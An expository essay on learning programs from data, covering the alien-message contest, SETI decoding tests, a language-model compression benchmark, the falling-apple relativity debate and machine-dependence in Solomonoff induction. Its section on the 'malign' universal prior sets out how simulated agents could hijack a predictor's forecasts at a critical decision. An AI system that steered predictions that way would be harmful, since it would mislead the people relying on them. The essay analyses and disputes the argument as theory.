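*Contest: An Alien Message*, posted in June 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, asked readers to imagine that a friend at NASA had sent them a binary file with no explanation. They had two weeks to find a short program that would generate it, and they could work together. The organiser granted that the story's feat might be easy for Solomonoff induction, and wanted evidence on whether bounded agents such as people could do anything similar.

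The file was 16,760 bytes long. A standard zip program reduced it to 59 per cent of its size, so it had structure. One reader drew it as an image eight bytes wide and saw that one column hardly changed. Another found that every eighth byte was 63, 64, 191 or 192. These are typical leading bytes of ordinary-sized numbers in double-precision floating point, the 8-byte format that most computers use for decimals. Read in this format, the file became 2,095 numbers between about -4 and 4.2, beginning 1.3, 2.1, -0.5, 0.65, 1.05.

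Readers then noticed that a number was often followed by its negative, and that some numbers were half of an earlier one. One reader counted the differing bits between every pair of numbers, much as the story's analysts had done with their groups. The similar pairs lay on straight lines, and the ratio of their positions was close to a power of 0.74. Each number seemed to depend on others about three quarters of the way from the start of the file to its own position, so comparing only immediate neighbours would have missed the connection.

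A reader called harfe put these observations together and found the rule. The program keeps its numbers in a queue and looks at the next two, x and y. If neither is larger than 2 in size, it removes both and adds xy + 1, x - y and y - x to the end of the queue. Otherwise it removes only x and adds x/2. The first steps are these:

| Next two numbers | Removed | Added to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.65 |
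| 2.1, -0.5 | 2.1 | 1.05 |
| -0.5, 0.65 | both | 0.675, -1.15, 1.15 |
| 1.05, 0.675 | both | 1.70875, 0.375, -0.375 |

harfe's Python program is less than 500 characters long, about 3 per cent of the size of the file, and its output has the same checksum as the original. According to *Alien Message Contest Solution*, the organiser's account of the result, this took two days.

A group of people recovered an exact rule from 134,080 unexplained bits, but their task was easier than the one in the story. The file used the same number format as the readers' own computers, so recognising it gave them a decoder that would otherwise have taken many bits to specify. One participant was disappointed that the encoding was so trivial, and the organiser came to regret choosing it and thought the puzzle a little too easy. The file also contained every number the process had produced, whereas a scientist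 usually sees a few measurements from a much larger system. The organiser still counted the result as a point in favour of intelligence.

A sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, used a program of similar length that did only integer arithmetic and took nearly ten minutes to run. Its author expected nobody to solve it, and said it was partly meant to show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. In the first contest, each number was a simple function of two earlier ones, so readers could find and check part of the rule before they had the rest. For a reader who cannot try every program, such intermediate clues may matter more than the program's length.

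### Other attempts to read unknown data

Several other trials used messages that people were meant to understand. In *Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009), Busch wrote a message of about 75,000 bits, not counting repetitions, and Reddick decoded it in about twelve hours, mostly with pencil and paper. She first noticed that two strings occurred equally often and were far more common than the rest, and correctly guessed that they were opening and closing brackets. Then she found the signs for "equals" and "does not equal", the notation for numbers, arithmetic, some physics and finally a description of the solar system. The step from mathematics to physics was the hardest. Five undergraduates spent up to an hour each on the same message, and three of them identified the brackets.

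In 2016 the astronomer René Heller posted 1,902,341 bits on social media as a pretend message from aliens. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) reports 66 correct solutions in just over five weeks, about half of them fully independent. The message's length was a clue, because it factors into the primes 7, 359 and 757, which leaves very few ways to lay the bits out as pages of equal size. The correct layout is seven pages of 359 by 757. The message in Yudkowsky's story is 2^22 bits long, which allows every power of two up to that size as a row width, so his analysts need the correlations to find the right one. Heller argues that no test on Earth can be truly blind, because sender and receiver share too much culture.

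A harder case began in May 2023, when a Mars orbiter transmitted a message designed by the artist Daniela de Paulis and her collaborators. According to the European Space Agency, an online community of 5,000 people took ten days to extract the message from the radio signal, as an image of white dots on black. Working out what the dots depicted took until June 2024. *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* quotes the solution from a father and daughter. It was a cellular automaton, the kind of theory that turns out to be wrong in the story. They ran a simple reversible rule on the 625 dots for 6,625 steps, and the dots formed diagrams of five amino acids. The picture lasts for only one step, so someone with the correct rule who stopped a few steps early might have seen nothing and given up.

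In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task. They showed the models sequences of bytes and asked for the shortest program that would print each one. One sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, joins a list of arbitrary numbers to several runs that rise by a fixed step, then repeats part of the list. The standard compressor gzip could not shorten it. Encoding it with a language model's probabilities took 416 bits, not counting the model itself, and a program in a small language built for such sequences took 320.

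On artificial sequences built from simple rules, Llama-3.1-405B wrote programs with the wrong output about two thirds of the time and GPT-4o about half the time. A program that listed the numbers would have counted as correct, so the models lost accuracy by trying to be brief. Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The researchers also trained a far smaller model on a million pairs of programs and outputs. It beat the larger models on new sequences from the same generator but did poorly on real audio, text and DNA.

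## Three frames of a falling apple: what small data cannot settle

In the most disputed claim of *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky writes that a Bayesian superintelligence looking through an ordinary webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might think Newton's mechanics more likely, but general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". He adds that it might guess general relativity from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

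In Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other with a force that weakens as the square of the distance between them. In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, mass curves space and time, and a falling apple follows the straightest path available, with no gravitational force acting on it. The two theories make almost identical predictions about apples.

"Under direct consideration" could mean only that general relativity has some weight above zero. This is true for the universal predictor before it sees the first frame, because it gives every computable theory a positive weight, including infinitely many absurd ones. The phrase could also mean that the theory has enough weight, say one part in a thousand, that a predictor with limited time would work out its consequences. Or it could mean that the predictor could rely on the theory, for instance to correct the clocks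 of navigation satellites. Yudkowsky seems to mean the second, since he allows that Newtonian mechanics might have more weight. Whether he is right depends on the prior and on what the frames contain.

### What three heights contain

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 1 mm of the scene. An apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.45 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. It therefore falls 16.35 mm in the second interval, 10.9 mm more than in the first, and this difference measures its acceleration.

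If each reading is typically off by half a pixel, the error in this difference is 0.5 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 1.2 pixels. The 4 is there because the middle height counts twice. The predictor can therefore estimate the acceleration to about 11 per cent. Its estimate is 10.9 pixels per frame per frame, which it can't convert to metres and seconds from the three heights alone.

The frames also don't show that the acceleration is constant. Some parabola passes through any three heights, so testing for constant acceleration requires a fourth frame. Even that test is weak, because the error in the comparison is then 2.2 mm, and a change in acceleration of a fifth from one interval to the next could go undetected.

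Relativistic corrections at the Earth's surface are about 7 parts in 10 billion, which on 10.9 mm is less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. The predictor also has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames, so it could not distinguish a correction this small and uniform from a slight change in that strength.

### Theories that predict the same frames

If two theories give the data the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds unchanged. Suppose general relativity takes 200 bits more to specify than a rival that predicts the same frames. The odds of general relativity against the rival are 2^-200, or about 1 in 10^60, both before and after the apple falls. More computing power would help a predictor work out what each theory implies, but it wouldn't change these odds, because both theories predict the same frames.

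Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ slightly. But even if the predictor knew the strength of gravity exactly, and the reading errors were independent, three frames would give on average about 3 × 10^-17 bits of evidence for the correct theory. Making up 200 bits would take 7 × 10^18 sets of three frames, or more than 20 billion years of film at ten sets a second.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* points out that every model has rivals that agree with it on all past data but make different predictions from, say, 2020 onward. The paper chooses the shortest. To compare theories that are only approximately right, it proposes adding to each theory's length the length of a table correcting its errors. For an apple seen through a webcam, Newton's table is already empty, so any extra length in general relativity cannot be offset by a shorter table.

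By contrast, the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the Sun moves by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). But adding a correction for Mercury to Newton's theory might take only a few dozen bits, so Mercury alone would close only a small part of a 200-bit gap. The gap closes when Newton's theory needs corrections for other phenomena too, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun and the slower running of clocks at lower altitudes, because general relativity covers them all without getting any longer.

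### titotal's apples

In 2023 the computational physicist titotal published a critique called *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* It takes Yudkowsky's claim in a strong sense, which requires a superintelligence to assign a high probability to Newton's law of gravity after seeing three frames of a falling apple, and a decently high probability to general relativity after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass.

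titotal concedes a good deal. The laws of physics are short, and the first image rules out a vast number of possible worlds. Two images of a slightly rotated apple could reveal a solid object, because points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, and markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. But these early gains are misleading, titotal argues, because later frames mostly repeat what earlier ones have shown.

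A fall of about a metre spans 14 frames, which would be enough to measure the acceleration to within about 0.2 per cent. One more decimal digit of precision would take a hundred such falls. If the lens stretches the picture by 1 per cent, recording more falls will not correct the error. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, which records an enormous number of almost useless bits.

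The planet is also missing from the frames. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the predictor must suppose that something outside the picture is about 10^25 times heavier than anything in it, with a centre millions of times further away. In titotal's view, Ockham's razor favours theories that need no such object: the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or objects accelerate unless something stops them.

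This does not follow from the universal prior, which penalises long descriptions rather than large objects, and "10^25" is a short description. Hutter estimates that it takes only about 75 bits to pick out our Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, and 3 more to pick out the Earth. A planet outside the picture may therefore take fairly few bits to describe. Still, "everything accelerates downwards at the same rate" predicts the same frames without specifying a planet, masses or distances. It therefore has a higher prior probability than Newton's law, and it remains more probable after the frames are seen.

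The frames can't establish the inverse-square part of the law either. Under Newton's law, gravity weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million for every metre of height. Under an inverse-cube law, it would weaken by nearly 5 parts in 10 million. A measurement accurate to only 11 per cent can't distinguish the two.

titotal also argues that a film of two falling apples would count against Newton, since they fall side by side without approaching each other. Some of the figures need correcting, as the table shows for two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart.

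| Quantity | titotal | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction between the apples | 2 × 10^-12 newtons | 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10^-12 m/s² | 2.7 × 10^-11 m/s² |
| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet, with no other forces | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The main error seems to be that titotal did not divide the force by the mass. The critique also gives Mercury's anomaly as 38 arcseconds instead of 43. Even with these corrections, the movement is too small for the webcam to detect, because 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over many films might not remove the effect of the air, since two apples side by side could alter the airflow in a way that always pushes them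 together.

This doesn't make the film evidence against Newton, because his law leaves the strength of gravity to be measured. If the distance between the apples changes by less than half a millimetre during a one-metre fall, that rules out only strengths more than about 90 million times the real one. For much weaker strengths, Newton's law and the hypothesis that apples don't attract each other predict the same film, so the film doesn't change the odds between them.

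The blade of grass poses a similar problem. How far it bends depends on its stiffness compared with its weight, so a stiff, heavy blade can take the same shape as a light, flexible one. Halving the strength of gravity has the same effect on the shape as doubling the stiffness. titotal adds that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that a webcam can't record.

Finally, titotal reveals that the two pictures in the critique, one of an apple and one of grass, came from computer graphics projects whose code contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. No predictor could find either law in the pictures, because neither was used to make them. Somebody must have made the pictures, and the programmer's world has laws of its own, but those laws need not resemble the ones in the pictures. To make an apple fall, a programmer needs only a constant downward acceleration.

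### What else is in the picture

So far the predictor has used three numbers per film. A colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains 22 million bits before compression. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 to 160,000 bits. A single frame is over a hundred times longer than the larger figure, so the limits on inference don't exclude Yudkowsky's claim. The difficulty is knowing how many of those 22 million bits help distinguish one set of physical laws from another.

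Readers of *That Alien Message* have suggested many clues. A film of a falling rock might reveal the air's density through drag, the planet's composition through the rock's appearance, and the camera's structure through lens flare. The shape of water droplets depends on surface forces, and the blue of the sky depends on how air molecules scatter light.

Some of these clues are very faint. In the first three frames, air resistance changes the acceleration of a 0.1 kg apple by less than one part in 2,000, while the measurement is uncertain by one part in nine. A webcam records colour as only three numbers per pixel, each a total over a broad band of wavelengths. Many different spectra give the same three numbers, so the image loses the narrow dark lines that astronomers use to recognise hydrogen in sunlight. A glowing body's overall colour depends on its temperature, but the predictor would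 have to work this out without knowing the temperature or what the camera's filters let through.

Geometry is more promising. Defenders of the claim have sketched how one might decode a single frame, starting from 1,572,864 unexplained bytes. The values nearly repeat every 3 bytes and again every 1,024 triplets, which suggests a grid of 1,024 by 512 cells with three numbers in each. The searcher then tries short programs that could produce such a grid. One is a ray tracer, which draws a line from a viewpoint through each cell into an imaginary three-dimensional scene and computes the colour of whatever the line hits. With a red sphere, a green plane, a blue plane and a lamp, it would produce something like an apple above a lawn. The searcher adjusts the shapes until the output stops getting closer to the frame, then looks for patterns in the remaining errors.

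A ray tracer needs only geometry, and programmers have written one in 35 lines of code. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, that is 11,200 bits. Suppose the apple is a disc 200 pixels across, and that treating it as a lit sphere saves half a bit on each of its 31,400 pixels compared with a flat drawing. The saving on this one object is 15,700 bits, which exceeds the length of the program and leaves about 4,500 bits to describe the scene. A Bayesian mixture could well favour a third dimension after seeing one picture.

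Critics of the procedure object that real files are rarely so simple. Cameras usually compress their pictures, and even an uncompressed file could encode its pixels in many ways. If each pixel takes 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels and 39,711 ways to divide them among four. This matters less if the predictor receives raw pixel values, as Yudkowsky's webcam would allow. A deeper difficulty is that enlarging the whole scene and moving it proportionally further away leaves the picture unchanged, so the predictor can't tell from geometry alone whether the apple is 7 centimetres wide or 7 kilometres.

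A predictor with unlimited computing power could run a short program for a whole universe and then specify which camera in it took the picture, instead of describing apples, grass, light and cameras separately. If the laws take 16,000 bits and finding the camera takes a few hundred, this might be much shorter than the separate descriptions. But a universe like ours also contains many chance events, such as the mutations that led to apples, and the program would have to list the outcomes that affected the picture. Nobody knows how long that list would be, or whether the shortest such program would contain general relativity rather than a simpler law of gravity. This seems to be the best argument for giving general relativity appreciable weight, but it depends on the other contents of the picture, and the apple's fall contributes almost nothing.

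### Einstein's shortcut

Einstein developed general relativity from very little data about gravity. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that Einstein studied the known laws of physics, asked what a law of gravity would look like if it shared their general character, and used Mercury's orbit only to check the resulting theory.

One of those laws was his own special relativity of 1905, which allows no influence to travel faster than light. Newton's gravity breaks this rule. *General relativity and its tests*, a university lecture, points out that in Newton's theory we would feel the change at once if the Sun moved, although its light takes over eight minutes to reach us. Einstein began work on the problem in 1907, when the physicist Johannes Stark commissioned a review article from him. According to *general relativity pathway*, the article was meant to establish whether existing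 theories of physics could be fitted to the new account of space and time.

Einstein also noticed that someone in a closed room can't tell whether the room is standing on a planet or accelerating through empty space. He knew that an object's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. According to Yudkowsky, Einstein then wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he thought it should have.

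The 200-bit gap could shrink or even reverse for someone who already accepts special relativity, because general relativity may then take few extra bits, while Newton's instantaneous force needs an exception to a general rule. The central equation of general relativity fits on one line, but its symbols stand for ideas about curvature that also need defining, and the total length depends on the machine.

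But the apple film doesn't supply this background. Light crosses a one-metre scene in about 3 billionths of a second, a ten-millionth of the interval between frames, so a world with infinitely fast light would produce the same film. One falling apple can't show that heavy and light objects fall alike. Even titotal's spaceship, a rival explanation of the film, is essentially Einstein's closed room. The room was a clue for Einstein because he already knew a good deal about gravity and acceleration and wanted to know why they should look the same, a question that someone who had seen only the film would have no reason to ask.

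Yudkowsky gives another reason for doubt in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). He argues that picking out one correct hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, even if the choice feels like a hunch, and concludes that Einstein must have had strong evidence for general relativity by the time he wrote down its equations. By the same reasoning, a predictor with limited time needs evidence to direct its attention to general relativity, and three heights provide little. If the predictor initially considered all accelerations from 0 to 100 pixels per frame per frame equally likely, the heights would give it about 4 bits.

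A reader of the essay objected that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein could just have been lucky. Yudkowsky replies in a later essay that Einstein succeeded several times in a row and that the space of theories is too large for luck to explain this. He also warns that we remember the people who reasoned from little evidence and turned out to be right. In any case, a superintelligence might invent general relativity without using the apple or any other evidence, by exploring curved geometries for their own sake.

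### Choosing what to look at

One reader of *That Alien Message* complained that the predictor only watches, whereas learning from a rock requires dropping it and comparing it with one you didn't drop.

Suppose that in every film, someone drops a light apple from half a metre and a heavy one from a metre. The light apple always lands after 0.32 seconds and the heavy one after 0.45. Either the height or the weight could determine the time, and a thousand more films of the same kind would not change the odds between these two theories. But an experimenter can settle the question with a single drop, by releasing the light apple from a metre. If it lands after 0.45 seconds, height determines the time.

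An experimenter can also look for places where two theories disagree by more than the measurement error. General relativity implies that a clock floating 10 km above the ground gains about 94 nanoseconds a day on one below, whereas Newton's theory implies no difference at all. Clocks that can be compared to within a nanosecond would therefore provide over 6,000 bits of evidence against the unmodified Newtonian theory in one day, enough to outweigh the 200-bit gap many times over. (A rival with a special correction for high clocks would survive, but it would have to pay for the correction in length.)

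Control over the surroundings also matters. titotal's example is Henry Cavendish, who measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century. His equipment included a 160 kg ball, a balance sensitive to tiny twisting forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts that would otherwise have masked the force he was measuring.

Intervention is not always necessary, though. Astronomers could not move the planets, but Saturn happens to be about 25 times as far from the Sun as Mercury is. An inverse-square law implies that the Sun accelerates Mercury about 600 times as strongly as Saturn, while an inverse-cube law implies about 15,000 times. These predictions differ so much that rough observations of the two orbits are enough to choose between the laws.

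## Two universal machines that disagree

The 200-bit gap between general relativity and its rival was an assumption, because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. The invariance theorem limits how far two machines, A and B, can disagree. Let t be the translator that lets A run B's programs. Putting t in front of the shortest program for a string x on B gives a program for x on A, so

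K(x) on A ≤ K(x) on B + length(t)

The same holds with the machines swapped, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer translator.

The difference between the predictors is bounded in the same way. By dominance, with weight 2^-length(t), A's predictor has a total log loss at most length(t) bits higher than B's on any string. If each translator is 1,000 bits long, the losses over a million observations differ by at most a thousandth of a bit per observation.

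The theorem offers limited reassurance because it fixes the two machines first and lets the data vary. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, points out that we can reverse the order: given one machine and a particular string, we can find a second machine on which the string's complexity differs by as much as we like. For this reason, some mathematicians call the complexity of a single finite string meaningless. The rate at which complexity grows is more robust. Changing the universal machine does not affect, for example, whether the complexity of longer and longer pieces of a sequence grows in proportion to their length or only to its logarithm.

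### A machine with a favourite theory

Under one absurd theory about coin tosses, each toss has a 90 per cent chance of matching the next bit of the complete works of Shakespeare, written in binary. On an ordinary universal machine, this theory takes millions of bits because its program has to contain the text. In this example, the rival theory that the coin is fair takes 20 bits.

Now build a second machine. If its program starts with a 1, it follows the Shakespeare theory and uses any later bits as a source of randomness. If the program starts with 981 zeros, it runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. Any other program prints nothing. The new machine is universal, because 981 zeros serve as a translator for every ordinary program. But the Shakespeare theory now has a one-bit program, while the fair coin needs 981 + 20 = 1,001 bits. The new predictor gives a string x the probability

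M(x) = 1/2 × (Shakespeare theory's probability for x) + 2^-981 × (ordinary predictor's probability for x)

Before the first toss, the Shakespeare theory has 2^1000 times the weight of the fair-coin theory. The fair-coin theory catches up only when it has assigned the observed tosses 2^1000 times the probability that the Shakespeare theory assigned them, a log-likelihood advantage of 1,000 bits. If the coin is fair, on average half of the tosses will match the text. A theory that assigns probability q to each match then loses an average of -(1/2) × log2(4q(1-q)) bits per toss to the fair-coin theory, so it keeps its lead longer when q is closer to 1/2.

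| Chance of a match, according to the theory | Average evidence per toss for the fair coin | Tosses needed to overcome 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 bits | 1,360 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 34,000 |
| 51% | 0.00029 bits | 3.5 million |

After fifty tosses, someone's predictions would depend almost entirely on the choice of machine. By a million tosses, the 90 per cent theory would have long since lost its influence, and the 1,000 bits of loss it caused would be 0.1 per cent of the total log loss.

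But more data don't always help. Suppose the favoured theory says that the sun will rise on each of the first 10,000 days and never again. For 10,000 days it agrees with the theory that the sun always rises, so the 1,000-bit gap stays the same. The predictor is therefore almost certain that the sun won't rise on day 10,001, and only that day's sunrise refutes the favoured theory. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that, in general, for any short record and any continuation of it, some universal machine predicts that continuation.

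### What the long run guarantees

The theorems do imply two kinds of agreement between the predictors. The difference in their log loss per observation shrinks to zero on any sequence. If a computable source generates the data, both predictors also converge to its probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other.

Neither guarantee makes the forecasts agree on every sequence. Sterkenburg proves that every universal machine can be paired with another so that the forecasts of their two predictors do not converge on some infinite sequence. The proof builds on a construction by Hutter and Muchnik, who found a sequence that passes every computable test of randomness, but for which some universal predictor's forecasts never converge to the right probabilities.

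Two predictors' forecasts can differ forever while their total losses stay within a constant of each other, because gains on some bits can cancel losses on others. Suppose one predictor gives every bit that occurs a probability of 1/2, and another gives these bits 3/5 and 5/12 in turn. Since 3/5 × 5/12 = 1/4, the two have the same total loss after every second bit, yet their forecasts never converge.

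Simpler families of predictors come to agree more reliably. After 10,000 tosses, Laplace's rule and a more cautious version of it, (h+50)/(n+100), differ by less than 0.005, whatever the tosses were, and the gap keeps shrinking. Universal predictors don't always converge, so Rathmanner and Hutter go too far when they write that the predicted continuation becomes independent of the machine as the data grow. Sterkenburg corrects a similar statement in his own earlier work. Any computable source produces the exceptions with probability zero. For anyone with a finite amount of data, the size of the constant matters more than these exceptions.

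### Choosing a machine

Kolmogorov hoped that the reasonable choices of machine would differ little. One way to make "reasonable" precise is to prefer machines with short descriptions. This would exclude the Shakespeare machine, whose description has to contain the plays. But a machine with a short description can still give a predictor that is slow to learn a simple pattern. Suppose the fair coin replaces the Shakespeare theory, so that a program starting with 1 just copies coin flips to the output, and 981 zeros lead to the ordinary machine as before. "Wait for 981 zeros" is a short instruction, so this machine's description is hardly longer than the ordinary one's. Yet if "repeat 01" takes 20 bits on the ordinary machine, the new predictor needs 1,000 bits of 010101... before it gives the pattern the same weight as a fair coin.

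The size of a machine also depends on the language we use to measure it. The Shakespeare machine is small in a language with a one-letter name for the works of Shakespeare. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that agreeing on a natural encoding may seem easier than agreeing on a natural machine, but they admit that the core problem remains. The convergence theorem doesn't help us choose either, because it holds for every universal machine. Sterkenburg notes that justifying a preference for natural machines requires a further theorem that applies only to them.

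In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a universal machine by averaging over all of them. Random input sometimes begins with a translator, which makes one universal machine behave like another, and further random input can turn that machine into a third. This defines a random walk among machines. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, these shares could serve as weights that don't depend on the starting machine. Machines that are hard to imitate, such as the Shakespeare machine, should get little weight. But a random walk among infinitely many machines need not settle into fixed shares, and Müller proved that this one doesn't. He concluded that "there is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

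Rathmanner and Hutter are more hopeful about background knowledge. We can put what we already know, perhaps all of science, before the data and have the predictor continue the combined string. Or we can give the machine this knowledge as extra input and measure the length of each hypothesis given that knowledge. An encyclopaedia of ten million bits would eliminate the original Shakespeare theory long before the first toss, because its English prose doesn't match the plays 90 per cent of the time.

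This treatment would not correct every machine. Suppose that programs starting with 1 give the same output as on the ordinary machine for the first ten million bits and then switch to Shakespeare, while the ordinary programs still need 981 zeros in front. The switching programs predict the encyclopaedia exactly as well as the ordinary ones, so they still have their 980-bit lead at the first toss. Nobody would pick such a machine by accident. Background knowledge may therefore work well in practice, but only if the machine was fairly sensible to begin with.

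Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on the machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice. By 2009 he had come to see the choice as an unavoidable, subjective part of the method and a way to include prior information. This seems the most defensible position, but accepting it means giving up the hope that the universal prior would determine what everyone should believe before seeing any data.

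### Neth's dilemma

When critics object that Solomonoff induction's predictions depend on the choice of universal machine, its defenders usually reply that the predictors converge. To the objection that the predictions are uncomputable, they reply that computable approximations exist. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that these two replies are incompatible. The full predictor converges for every computable source, but no computable predictor does. Sterkenburg notes that two approximations may therefore disagree forever, even on data from a computable source.

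The Shakespeare machine is an extreme example. An approximation limited to programs of up to 900 bits includes a vast number of theories on the ordinary machine but only one on the Shakespeare machine, where every other theory needs at least 981 bits. After a billion tosses of a fair coin, the approximation on the Shakespeare machine would still assign a probability of 90 per cent to the next bit of Shakespeare.

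A proponent who wants a usable method must therefore give up universal convergence, and then the choice of machine can permanently affect the predictions. Raising the limits as more data arrive doesn't help, because a procedure that raises them by a computable rule is still a computable predictor, and nobody can follow a procedure that raises them without one.

Rathmanner and Hutter, writing before Neth, defended the ideal by comparing it to perfect chess. No computer will ever search the complete tree of possible games, but in 1997 a program that searched part of it and used rules of thumb for the rest beat the world champion. The comparison shows that an unreachable ideal can be useful, but chess has only one game tree, while there are infinitely many universal predictors. Sterkenburg observes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on some machine,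 so the advice to approximate the ideal doesn't rule out any computable predictor.

A more modest reply is to give up the claim to universality. We could use mixtures over a large class of sources, such as those computable by programs of limited length and speed, and keep convergence within that class. This accepts one side of the dilemma, but we lose little if the sources we meet belong to the class.

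### Learning the machine from earlier data

If no argument singles out one universal machine, data might still do so. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine an initial weight, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule on a dataset of separate sequences.

Because the sequences are separate, every machine starts afresh on each one and repeats its early mistakes. Suppose we begin with equal weights on the ordinary machine and the Shakespeare machine, and each sequence is 100 tosses of a fair coin. On each sequence, the Shakespeare machine's predictor loses about 75 bits more on average than someone who knows the coin is fair, while the ordinary machine's predictor loses at most 20 bits more. Each sequence shifts the odds towards the ordinary machine by at least 54 bits on average, so twenty sequences shift them by over 1,000. A single sequence, however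 long, can't shift them by more than 981 bits, because the Shakespeare machine eventually starts to imitate the ordinary one.

Young proves that the total excess loss over the dataset has a fixed limit, which depends on the initial weight of the process that generated the data. The average excess per sequence therefore falls to zero. Young also proves that every such weighting of machines is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some single universal machine, so learning from the dataset amounts to replacing one machine with another that suits the data better. The initial weights on the machines are still arbitrary, and the method is as uncomputable as the original. But it describes how someone could predict a short new sequence well after seeing many earlier ones from the same source.

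### Is the universal prior malign?

The Shakespeare theory did well because somebody built a machine to favour it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that ordinary machines may have a similar problem, because much of the universal prior's weight may belong to programs that simulate other worlds whose inhabitants deliberately influence the predictions. People who accept this argument call the universal prior "malign".

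A short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws, and the universal prior doesn't penalise programs for running a long time. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes and work out that people elsewhere use the prior to make decisions. Some of them may want to influence those decisions.

A program that predicts by simulating a universe must specify the universe's laws and where in it to read the output. The inhabitants could look for places that are especially easy to specify and write their own bits there. They would simulate our world and copy our data, then change the continuation when an important decision depends on it. Until then, their program predicts as well as the correct one, so the data provide no evidence against it.

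Which program gets more weight then depends on their lengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laws of either universe take 1,000 bits to specify. The correct program also needs 300 bits to locate the camera that records our data, for a total of 1,300. The inhabitants' program needs 50 bits for an easily specified output location and, if they divide their efforts among 2^100 possible targets, another 100 bits to pick out the output aimed at us. Its total is 1,150 bits, which gives it 2^150 times the weight of the correct program. Christiano's crucial premise is that nobody placed our camera where it would be easy to specify, whereas the inhabitants choose an output location that is easy to specify and concentrate on predictions that matter.

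The convergence theorem limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. If the correct program is 1,300 bits long, the predictor makes at most about 1,300 wrong guesses, but one at a critical moment might be enough for the inhabitants.

One objection is that picking a target may take far more than 100 bits. The inhabitants have to single out our universe and our camera from all the data that anyone might want to predict. If they favour simple targets, as the universal prior does, this choice takes about as many bits as the correct program, and specifying their own laws and output location takes more. The argument works only if our data can be singled out by its importance in far fewer bits than by its physics. The inhabitants would also have to guess which universal machine we use, since that determines which locations are easy to specify, and groups with different aims might compete for the same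 locations.

Another objection is that nobody can run the full predictor, so the inhabitants have no one to influence. A predictor with a strict time limit would exclude programs that simulate billions of years of history. Defenders can reply that some faster program might reason about the predictor's users without simulating a whole universe. That is possible, but it is a separate claim, and the fact that a universe has a short description does not support it.

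Some people accept the conclusion about the weights but don't consider it a defect. Someone who sincerely held the universal prior would think it likely that her observations came from such a simulation, so the altered prediction would be reasonable by her own standards. This position is consistent, but it would be a good reason for the rest of us to use a different prior.

The dispute remains unresolved because it depends on the lengths of programs that nobody has written and on the motives of hypothetical beings. But the universal prior can't be malign on every machine. By the same construction as before, we can build a universal machine on which the correct program is one bit long. That program then has half of the prior weight, so the predictor's total log loss is at most one bit more than that of someone who knew the source, whatever the inhabitants of other universes write. However,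 to build this machine we would already have to know the correct program.

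## A sequence built to defeat any computable predictor

Neth's dilemma relies on the fact that no computable predictor converges to the truth for every computable source. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his rule, as an objection to Carnap's inductive logic. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam required that a method of induction eventually pick up any computable pattern and that a computer be able to carry it out, but no method can meet both requirements.

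A computable predictor is a program that reads any string of bits and always outputs a probability that the next bit is a 1. For any such predictor, the proof constructs a sequence one bit at a time, starting from the empty string. At each step, it runs the predictor on the bits so far. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, the next bit is a 0, and otherwise it is a 1. A program can follow these steps, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never learns the pattern, because it never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

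### Beating a frequency counter

Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (k+1)/(n+2) after k ones in n bits. The recipe starts like this:

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Bit written next | Probability the rule gave that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

The result is 101010..., which any human reader could continue. Laplace's rule only counts ones and zeros, so its forecasts stay close to one half. Its log loss on the first six bits is 7.1 bits, more than the 6 bits from pure guessing.

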